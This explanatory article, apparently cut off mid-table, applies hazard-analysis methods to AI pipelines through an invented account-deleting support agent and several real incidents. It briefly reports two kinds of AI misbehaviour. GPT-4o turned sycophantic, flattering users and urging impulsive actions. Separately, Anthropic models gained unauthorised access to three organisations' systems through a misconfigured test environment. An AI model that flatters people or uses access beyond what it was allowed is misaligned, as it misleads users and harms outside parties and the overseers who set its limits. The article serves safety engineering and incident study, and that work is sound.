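# Hazard analysis of combined component failures in multi-stage AI deployment pipelines

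## What a combined failure is and which methods look for it

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out in advance how a system could cause harm. Its standard methods were developed for missiles, aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight basic steps for assessing the safety of such systems. Hazard analysis is the first, before risk assessment, the design of safeguards, and testing.

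An AI product that answers customers or acts on their behalf is also a system in this sense. A language model produces most of what customers see, but software selects its input, and software and people check its output. This chain of stages is a pipeline. Sometimes one broken stage is enough to cause harm, but often another stage catches the mistake. Harm then occurs only if a second thing goes wrong at the same time, or if the first happens under bad conditions. A *combined failure* is a hazard that arises only when two or more faults, changes or operating conditions are present together.

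In ordinary computing, system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several faults that existed side by side (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, 2004). Such failures are hard to analyse because a system with a broken part has to be analysed as a different system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a four-engine aircraft. The aircraft lands differently with one engine out, and with two out there are six cases to consider, depending on which two have failed.

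### A support agent that can delete accounts

Take an invented but ordinary product, a customer-support agent with the power to delete accounts. It has eight components, in this order:

1. The router sorts each message by type and picks the workflow that will handle it.
2. The retriever fetches the customer's account record and the relevant help pages.
3. The input filter blocks messages and retrieved text that contain attempts to manipulate the model.
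4. The language model writes the reply and, if the conversation seems to call for it, proposes a deletion.
5. The rule-based action check compares the proposal with fixed rules: the person has signed in, the account is theirs, no legal hold applies.
6. The language-model judge, a second model, takes in the whole conversation and returns a verdict on whether the customer really asked for the deletion: approve, reject or doubtful.
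7. The human review queue holds the doubtful cases until a member of staff decides.
8. The alerting monitor counts executed deletions and pages an engineer when the count is unusually high.

These components run under four conditions that vary: load (requests per minute), input length, model version and hardware platform. The hazard is that the pipeline executes an unauthorised deletion, meaning one that the account's owner did not ask for or that the company's rules forbid.

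| Term | Meaning | Example in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The ordered set of software, model and human stages that turns a request into an output or action | The eight stages from router to monitor |
| Fault | A defect or wrong setting in a component, whether or not it has yet caused harm | A setting that counts a missing verdict from the judge as approval |
| Failure | A component does not do what the pipeline requires of it | The retriever returns another customer's record |
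| Failure mode | One specific way in which a component can fail | For the judge: wrong approval, wrong rejection, late verdict |
| Operating condition | A circumstance that is not itself a fault | Twice the usual number of requests per minute |
| Hazard | A system state that can lead to harm under some conditions | An unauthorised deletion has gone through; the customer loses data if no backup exists |
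| Latent fault | A fault that stays in place unnoticed until another event exposes it | The missing-verdict setting, in the months when every verdict arrives on time |
| Common cause | One event that makes several components fail | A model update after which the language model and the judge misread the same phrase |

Fault and failure are easy to confuse, partly because one turns into the other along the chain. Avižienis and colleagues put a third term between them, the error, which is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong. In the support agent, a corrupted index in the retriever is a fault. The wrong record sitting in memory is an error. When the retriever hands that record over, it has failed, and from the language model's side this failure is a fault arriving from outside. (Their word for a fault that has not yet produced an error is "dormant"; they keep "latent" for errors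 that nobody has detected.)

A component's failure modes should have separate entries because some can be harmless and others disastrous. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the system is lost only when both fail, and they fail independently, the chance of losing it is 1 in 1,000,000. But a short circuit in either amplifier brings down the whole system. Shorts make up 5% of failures in the example, and the analysts cautiously treat another 5% of miscellaneous failures as equally bad. The chance of losing the system through a single failure is then 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first figure. Similarly, a wrong rejection by the support agent's judge annoys a customer who wanted to leave, while a wrong approval removes a safeguard.

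For a language model, "what the pipeline requires of it" is always an incomplete standard. The National Academies point out that data specify the correct functioning of a machine-learned component, and that no data set covers every combination of inputs. Two engineers can disagree in good faith about whether the model failed when it took "I'm done with this" for a request to close the account. They are less likely to disagree about whether the customer wanted the account deleted, which is a reason to define the hazard at the level of the whole pipeline.

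### How every part can pass while the whole is unsafe

Suppose the team tests each component alone, with these illustrative numbers. The language model is allowed to propose an unwanted deletion in at most 5 of every 1,000 proposals, and it does so in 2. The judge must stop at least 95 of every 100 unwanted deletions, by rejecting them or sending them to staff, and it stops 98. The action check applies its rules correctly. The monitor raises an alert when testers feed it a sudden run of deletions. All four components pass. If the language model and the judge err independently, unwanted deletions get through at a rate of 2/1,000 × 2/100, or 4 in every 100,000 proposals.

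Then traffic doubles after a price rise, and half of the judge's verdicts arrive too late. The pipeline counts each missing verdict as approval. The rate becomes 2/1,000 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/100), which is about 1 in 1,000, or about 25 times the earlier rate. The other stages do not catch the extra deletions. The action check correctly passes them, since the customer has signed in and owns the account. Only a "doubtful" verdict sends a case to the human review queue, so a case without a verdict never reaches it. One extra deletion in every thousand barely changes the monitor's count.

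The component tests were sound for what they measured. The team could accept 5 bad proposals in 1,000 from the language model because a judge reviewed them, and the judge's test measured the verdicts it gave. No test covered what the pipeline does without a verdict, because that behaviour depends on how the two components connect, which was on neither team's list. Vesely and colleagues describe the same problem among subcontractors, where each assures the quality of its own product and the assembled system then shows failure modes that were not at all obvious from the separate parts.

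According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), part-by-part analysis gives the right answer only if each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and components have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions between them. The judge violates the first condition because it returns a verdict every time on a test bench with no competing requests, but sometimes fails to on a busy afternoon.

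### Coincidence, common cause and latent faults

Combined failures come about in different ways, and the differences matter because they call for different searches.

Independent faults can coincide. Suppose an engineer tidying the action check removes the rule that the account must belong to the person signed in. In the same month, a colleague rewords the judge's instructions, and the judge starts accepting "my partner wants this closed" as consent. If only one fault is present, the other safeguard still stops the deletion, but with both, a customer can close someone else's account. Multiplying the two safeguards' separate miss rates gives a fair estimate of how often both miss together, provided the same requests are not hard for both.

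Multiplying the components' failure probabilities is not valid when the failures have a common cause. Suppose that the language model and the judge both run on the same underlying model, and a new version of it misreads "close my ticket" as "close my account". The language model proposes deleting the account, and the judge approves the deletion because of the same misreading. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which share one. Related faults generally produce similar errors, meaning errors that the detection mechanisms in use cannot tell apart. However, independent faults sometimes produce similar errors too, and related faults sometimes produce different ones. Two safeguards that miss the same case therefore do not prove a shared cause, and an analyst has to trace what the components have in common.

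The same paper describes a limitation that applies to using a second copy of a model as a check. Redundant channels of identical design protect well against hardware faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against a design fault that the same input triggers every time. Protecting against such a fault requires channels with separate designs and implementations.

Leaving such causes out of the analysis makes the calculated probability of failure far too low. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analyst who considers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and duplicates the parts involved, which lowers the calculated probability of failure to 1 in 1,000,000. If events outside the boundary of the analysis have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, they are now the main source of risk, and the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated.

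Latent faults are a different case because nothing new needs to break. The support agent had the missing-verdict setting from the day someone chose it, but the fault was exposed only when the load changed. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that activates such a fault its activation pattern. They hold that most of the faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that their activation depends on rare and intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. Load above a certain level is one of their examples. An engineer who replays the failed request the next morning, with the servers idle, will probably see it handled correctly.

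One safeguard can also hide a latent fault in another. If the judge stops every deletion that a broken action check lets through, customers notice nothing, and the pipeline can run for months on one safeguard instead of the two its designers intended. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues point out that fault masking, in which a system routinely compensates for its faults, can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy. They recommend detecting and reporting errors even when the system has already compensated for them. In the support agent, that means recording every bad proposal that the action check wrongly lets through, whether or not the judge then stops it.

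The busy afternoon was a mix of these cases, because an ordinary misreading by the language model coincided with a latent fault that the load had exposed. Real incidents are often mixed too, so the labels are most useful as a list of things to look for.

### Four methods from older industries

Analysts can reason forward or backward. Forward (inductive) reasoning starts from a condition in one component and asks what happens to the system. Backward (deductive) reasoning starts from a state of the system, usually a bad one, and asks what could have caused it. Vesely and colleagues compare backward reasoning to the work of Sherlock Holmes.

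**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** comes from the US military, which issued procedures for it in 1949. NASA relied on it for decades. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early estimate of the chance of mission success was so low that it discouraged the agency from further numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. FMEA works forward from each failure mode to its effects on the component and the system, which the analyst records on a worksheet along with the means of detection and the severity. By default it does not consider combinations. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system unless nobody could detect it. In that case, the analyst must add a second failure and see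 whether the two together are critical or catastrophic. That rule fits latent faults well. The 1980 standard expressly excludes software, but engineers have since extended FMEA to it.

The double failure matrix is a forward method for analyzing pairs of failures, but Vesely and colleagues consider it feasible only for relatively simple systems. If each of the support agent's eight components had five failure modes, there would be 40 modes and 780 pairs to check at each load level.

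**Fault tree analysis** began in 1962, when H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it to study the Minuteman missile's launch control system. The nuclear industry took up numerical risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and by NASA's account the handbook by Vesely and colleagues became the leading guide to fault trees. The analyst starts with one hazard and works backward to its causes, drawing a logic diagram. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The analyst can then extract the smallest sets of events that produce the hazard, so the method covers combined failures by default. For the support agent, an AND gate might join "the model proposes an unwanted deletion", "the action check passes it" and "the judge does not stop it". The tree contains only the events the analyst thought to include,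 and each further hazard needs its own tree.

**The hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** comes from the chemical process industry. A team goes through each flow in a design and applies guide words such as "more", "no" or "late". For every deviation that makes sense, the members reason backward to its causes and forward to its consequences, then record both in a table with the existing safeguards. Leveson and Thomas note that HAZOP considers deviations rather than failures. This suits software. A team that asks "what if the verdict is late?" would find the bad setting in the support agent, even if nobody would have listed lateness as a way for the judge to fail. However, the team normally takes one deviation at a time, so it considers combinations only when a member raises them.

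**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** is the newest of the four methods, though engineers first used the systems theory behind it in missile and early-warning projects in the 1950s and 1960s. It works downward from losses and hazards to the control actions that could cause them, and produces a list of unsafe control actions with scenarios that explain how each could occur. STPA covers interactions between components by default, including those in which every component meets its requirements, but it does not enumerate combinations of faults. In one of the handbook's cases, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, so it disabled cars on a ferry, and they had to wait for tow trucks. Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that those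 methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson is a leading developer of STPA, and the handbook cites workshop presentations for some of the comparisons without giving the results, so the claim of completeness needs better support than the handbook provides.

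## Combined failures recorded in AI systems

Analysts use FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA to find hazards before they cause harm. An incident report is written afterwards, starting from a known harm and many conditions that were present that day. Most reports are chronological and mix necessary causes with coincidences, so an analyst has to separate them to learn which combination caused the harm.

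### Rewriting an incident as a combination

The rewriting takes five steps:

1. State the hazard in one sentence, with a threshold if the harm comes in degrees.
2. List the faults, changes and operating conditions that were present, with the dates on which each began and ended.
3. Ask of each one whether the hazard would have arisen without it, and note the evidence for the answer. A rollback that ended the trouble, a reproduction or a simulation counts for more than an investigator's opinion.
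4. Keep the events that the hazard needed. They are the combination. Record separately what the other events did, since some of them enlarge the harm or delay the diagnosis.
5. List the checks that ran, with what each one measured, and name the check that should have caught the combination.

The support agent failed on the busy afternoon because a late verdict from the judge combined with the missing-verdict setting and an unwanted proposal from the language model. The doubled traffic mattered only because it delayed the verdicts, and a network outage in front of the judge would have had the same effect. A test that withheld the judge's verdict would have exposed the setting.

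Step 3 can mislead when an incident has two sufficient causes. Suppose the judge misread the conversation and its verdict also arrived too late to stop a deletion. If only the delay is removed, the deletion still goes through because the judge wrongly approves it, and if only the misreading is removed, it still goes through because the verdict is late. Neither event looks necessary, so the analyst also has to try removing events in pairs.

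### Anthropic, 2025: three bugs and two combinations

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, between August and early September 2025.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than the average. About 30%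 of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

Whether this counts as a combined failure depends on the threshold in step 1. If the hazard is "some users get degraded answers", the routing error alone was enough to cause it. If the hazard is "more than one request in ten gets a degraded answer", it took both the routing error and the load-balancing change, which multiplied the affected share by 20. The load-balancing change would have been harmless with correct routing.

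A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each candidate and draws at random from the likelier ones. The compiler bug goes back at least to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. Engineers deployed a workaround. The cause turned out to be a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so operations that should have identified the same top token sometimes identified different ones.

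In late August 2025 engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch. Believing they had fixed the root cause, they also took out the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate routine whose small errors should affect only the least likely candidates. The compiler bug sometimes made the routine return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations. The failure therefore combined the bug, the missing workaround and a triggering batch size or configuration. Analysts need to treat this kind of masking separately when they list failure modes.

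The evidence for this combination differs between models. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. They found that the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

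The remaining bug was a misconfiguration on the TPU servers that began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic does not report that a second event was needed to trigger the bug.

Each of the three bugs degraded Claude on its own, and their overlap mainly slowed the diagnosis. Symptoms differed between platforms and occurred at different rates, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change.

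Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and "canary" releases to a small group first) missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could look at. A continuous quality test on the live production system, which Anthropic now plans, should have caught the routing error, because the share of requests affected can change after a release has passed its checks. Comparing the approximate routine directly with an exact one, at the batch sizes in use, would be far more sensitive to the compiler bug than a benchmark score.

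In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three separate changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explains that one change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. This fault appeared only after a session had been idle, so a tester who worked without a long break would never see it.

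### GPT-4o, 2025: changes that looked good separately

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why a model update was sycophantic. The update contained several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thinks each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. The suspected mechanism lies in reinforcement learning, where several reward signals rate the model's responses and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The update added a signal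 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 5 points and each of three changes raises it by 2. The net effect is −3 with one change and −1 with two. With all three it is +1, and training starts to favour flattery.

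It is less clear that the changes combined to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so a change that "looked beneficial individually" could still have been harmful on its own. The feedback signal alone might have produced most of the effect, in which case this was mainly a single fault, and the other changes contributed little. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train versions with different changes left out and measure sycophancy in each. The three named changes give eight possible versions, from none of the changes to all three, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

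OpenAI evaluated the merged model before launch, following its usual practice of testing many adjustments separately and then together. The offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, seemed to show that people liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

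The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its metrics include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that fed the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, training produces more of it, and the model then scores better on the test. OpenAI had not evaluated the merged model for sycophancy, and after the rollback it began adding such an evaluation to its deployment process.

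### GPT-2, 2019: two reversed signs

The next case comes from research and harmed no customers, but its combination of failures is unusually clear. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a style that people preferred. For one task, human labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

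A model that chases such a score without restraint stops writing English. When the researchers trained without any restraint, they got strings of words such as "easily easily easily!". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − βK, where K = log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gives to it. Text that the original model would hardly ever write has a tiny ρ and so a large K. β sets the strength of the penalty.

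A code cleanup introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not write out the algebra, but the outcome they describe fits the following reading, in which "the reward" means all of R.

| What the bug reverses | What training maximises | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − βK | Natural text that people like |
| The reward only | −r + βK | Incoherent text, since drift from natural language now earns points |
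| The penalty only | r + βK | Incoherent text, for the same reason |
| Both | −(r + βK) = −r − βK | Natural text that people like least |

The two reversals cancel out in the penalty but leave the score reversed. Either one alone would have produced gibberish, which is useless but obvious. With both, the model still wrote fluently, but it produced whatever the labellers had rated worst. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

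This failure required two sign errors, but one edit caused both, so multiplying the probabilities of two independent errors would greatly underestimate the risk.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeller stop the process. It would take less effort to score one continuation that people like and one that they hate before training starts, and confirm that the first scores higher. The model would have passed an automatic test for fluent English.

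### Tempe, 2018: perception, braking and supervision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system in control and one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

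| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle"; the system predicts that she is standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and begins a one-second suppression of braking |
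| 0.2 | The suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The perception software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. Each change erased the record of the woman's movement, so the system could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

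The braking design made this worse. After detecting an emergency, the system waited one second, without alerting the operator, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. It then braked at its permitted maximum only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed gradually and relied on the operator. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands.

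The operator was the last safeguard. She looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about six seconds before impact until about one second before.

The report has better evidence for step 3 than most. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own safety systems switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. When Uber simulated the crash with revised software from September 2018, the system began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

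Uber's simulation does not separate the effects of perception and braking, because the company had revised both. The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the braking design's contribution. The system let deceleration grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If it had started braking at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, and kept to that limit, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39, so removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little. If the car had instantly reached the full braking rate police measured for it at the site, it would have stopped in about 68 feet, with roughly 73 feet available. Real brakes take time to build up force, so this is a best case, but the limits on braking still mattered more than the delay.

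Five conditions combined to cause the crash: a pedestrian crossed where the software did not allow for one, the software failed to predict her path, its braking limits ruled out a hard stop, the Volvo provided no backup, and the operator was inattentive. The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. A list of necessary events does not rank them this way, because removing any one would prevent the hazard.

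Uber had several chances to catch the combination earlier. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it, but nobody had built this into the path-prediction software. About five months before the crash, the company cut the crew from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, so a test for broken parts would not have helped much, and hazards that involve no failed part need a different kind of search.

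### The cases side by side

| Case | Events in the combination | Evidence that each was necessary | Check that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing | Routing error; load-balancing change | Good for the large-scale harm; the routing error alone affected 0.8% of requests | Continuous quality tests on the production system |
| Claude, compiler | Latent compiler bug; removed workaround; certain batch sizes or configurations | Strong for Haiku 3.5, weaker for Opus 3, unconfirmed for Sonnet 4 | Comparison of approximate and exact results at the batch sizes in use |
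| GPT-4o | New feedback signal; possibly memory, fresher data and other changes | Weak: OpenAI's early assessment, with no published comparison of versions | Sycophancy evaluation of the merged model |
| GPT-2 | Reversed reward; reversed penalty, both from one edit | Strong in theory, from the reward formula | A sign test before training; a stop button for labellers |
| Tempe | Mid-block pedestrian; failed path prediction; braking limits; disabled Volvo systems; inattentive operator | Simulations and timing calculations, with perception and braking not fully separated | Risk assessment of mid-block crossings; regular review of operator video |

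### What case reports cannot show

These cases show that combined failures happen in AI systems, but not how common they are, because the cases were chosen for involving combinations. Companies also decide which of their incidents to write up, and few publish as much detail as Anthropic and OpenAI did here.

Even a thorough investigation seldom has the data needed to calculate a failure rate. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Nobody knows how often the operator was looking at a phone on those trips, or how often an attentive operator braked for someone the software had misjudged. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, but it mostly checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. The company's records also list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode,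 but not near misses. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test vehicle.

Most of the conditions for the crash had coincided earlier in the fatal trip without causing harm. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The software, the braking limits and the disabled Volvo systems were the same as at the time of the crash, but no pedestrian was in the car's path. If the trip had ended safely, there would have been no investigation and probably no record of this lapse as a warning.

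Combined failures that a safeguard stops are even harder to find. If a labeller had halted the GPT-2 run after ten minutes, the bug might have been recorded only in a commit message. Case reports mostly describe occasions when every safeguard failed, so they are a poor guide to which safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) report that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in a third party's test environment, and there was largely a single layer of defence in place. Anthropic's review of its records covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), or about 2 known incidents per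 100,000 runs. This rate covers only one company's security tests. It cannot show how often a misconfiguration leads to harm, because it does not give the number of runs in which the environment was misconfigured and nothing happened.

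## Listing failure modes and tracing them to a hazard

Case reports cover only the combinations of failures that have already caused trouble. To find the others, a team has to start from the design of its pipeline. The team decides what to include in the analysis, lists the components and the connections between them, and writes down how each can fail and under which conditions. This list is a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team then uses fault tree analysis, working backward from the hazard to see which of these events have to coincide to cause it.

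### Setting the boundary

An analysis needs an outer boundary and a level of detail. Vesely and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a telephone. If the problem is that nobody hears the bell from the far end of the house, the analyst can look only at the telephone itself, but static on the line may come from equipment miles away. They call the level of detail the limit of resolution, and once the analyst sets it, the analysis ignores interactions among anything smaller.

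The analysis of the support agent should cover everything that can cause or prevent a deletion: the eight stages, the settings that connect them, the account database and the tool that carries out deletions. It should also cover the backup system if the hazard is that a customer permanently loses data, but not if the hazard is an unauthorised deletion. If another company serves a language model used in the pipeline, the team cannot inspect that company's servers, but it can still list how a response might fail, such as by being wrong, late, missing or from a different version of the model.

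Boundaries can also shift over time. Vesely and colleagues advise reviewing the physical boundary after every change of operating phase or design. If a support agent gains a new tool in May, a boundary drawn in March won't include it, so the written analysis should include a date and the version of each component.

### From components to a worksheet

The team then lists the components and gives each connection its own entry. The entry records what the connection carries, how long the receiver waits, and what the receiver does if nothing arrives. For the judge's verdict, the last item would be the missing-verdict setting.

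*Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis* (Sharvia and Papadopoulos, 2008) describes components by four ways in which their inputs and outputs can deviate: omission, commission (an output produced inadvertently), wrong value, and wrong timing. These categories can help in listing failure modes. For the judge, they correspond to no verdict, a verdict on a case nobody submitted, a wrong verdict, and a late verdict. Wrong values are the main difficulty with language models, because a wrong approval has the same format as a right one and a format check will not detect it.

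A basic FMEA worksheet has little room for operating conditions. Vesely and colleagues describe a relative of FMEA, fault hazard analysis, which engineers first used to good effect on the Minuteman III missile. It suits projects that several organisations share, and it adds one column for any upstream component that could have caused the fault and another for the conditions, with their thresholds, to which the component being analysed is sensitive. The worksheet below combines both in its second column, and its last column gives the further event that would turn the failure into an unauthorised deletion.

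| Component and failure mode | Source and operating condition | Effect if the other safeguards work | How the team could detect it | Further event that leads to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever returns another customer's record (silent wrong output) | Corrupted index; customers with similar names | The model proposes deleting the wrong account, and the action check rejects it | Compare the record's account number with that of the signed-in customer | The ownership rule is missing from the action check |
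| Judge approves an unauthorised deletion (silent wrong output) | Reworded instructions; long conversations | The action check stops the deletion if it breaks a fixed rule | Staff re-read a sample of approvals | The action check misses it too, or no rule covers the case |
| Judge returns its verdict late | Overloaded servers; high load | The pipeline waits or refuses | Count timeouts | A setting counts a missing verdict as approval |
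| Reviewer does not act on an escalated case | Too few staff; weekends, many escalations | The queue refuses the case when it expires | Track the age of the oldest case | A setting approves expired cases |

In the rows for the judge and the reviewer, the language model has already proposed an unauthorised deletion. In the retriever's row, the model and the judge may both work correctly, since the customer did ask for a deletion, and only the ownership rule protects the other customer. The reviewer's inaction is harmless only because of how the queue treats expired cases, so the team has to check that setting.

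Teams often rank rows by a risk priority number, the product of ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice. This ranking works badly for combinations if the team rates each failure only on its own effect. Suppose late verdicts get 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 2 for detection, on illustrative scales of 1 to 10. Their risk priority number is 32, near the bottom of the list. With the bad setting also in place, severity rises to 10 and the number to 160. The team should rate severity a second time, assuming the event in the last column is also present.

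Vesely and colleagues warn that a worksheet can lead people to mistake form for substance and reduce the project to filling in forms. They also consider it foolhardy for an analyst to attempt a complex system alone. In the support agent, for example, the people who maintain the judge know what makes verdicts late, but the people who maintain the action check are more likely to know what happens after a late verdict.

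### Failure modes particular to machine learning

Many faults in a model arise before it is deployed. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, looks for these faults with process FMEA, a variant that examines the steps in making a product. It divides model development into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest it, validate it, preprocess it, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate the model, and analyse feedback from its use. The paper also calls this sequence a pipeline, though it produces a model rather than using one as the support agent's pipeline does.

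The template comes with failure modes, causes and good practices filled in for each step, and the team adds its own ratings, actions and owners. Guide words prompt the entries. Under preprocessing, for instance, the guide word "missing" prompts the failure mode of handling missing values poorly, which can bias the model, and the suggested control is a standard procedure for cleaning data. Some controls fit their failure modes less well. The one for wrongly scaled data is to automate feature engineering (the construction of input variables), which could just as easily repeat the mistake.

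The deployment step is the most relevant to combined failures. Schmitt and colleagues note that integration at this step can mask a model's failures and introduce new ones, and that scaling up can have effects nobody accounted for. Their control for masking is a performance threshold that the model must meet before deployment. This keeps out weak models but does not show which failures the surrounding software masks. They also say that a worked demonstration of the method is still to come, so the evidence for its benefits is currently limited to the record of process FMEA in other industries.

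A model can also contribute to a hazard without failing. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, separate three standards for an output. Accuracy is closeness to the true or optimal answer, the requirement is how much error the specification tolerates, and the safety threshold is the point at which the system becomes unsafe. An inaccurate output can meet the requirement and still be unsafe, and even an accurate output can be unsafe.

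They sort hazardous outputs by accuracy and by whether developers could have expected such behaviour from the model's validation, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Possible counterpart in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from lane markings that no longer apply | The judge correctly finds that the customer asked for a deletion, but the proposal names another customer's account |
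| Expected with error | Uncorrected sensor errors make lanes seem farther away than they are | The judge wrongly approves about as often as it did in tests, and this is too often |
| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft banks left, the best action by its training, where the rules of the air require a right bank | The model proposes deletion because its training rewarded closing complaints quickly |
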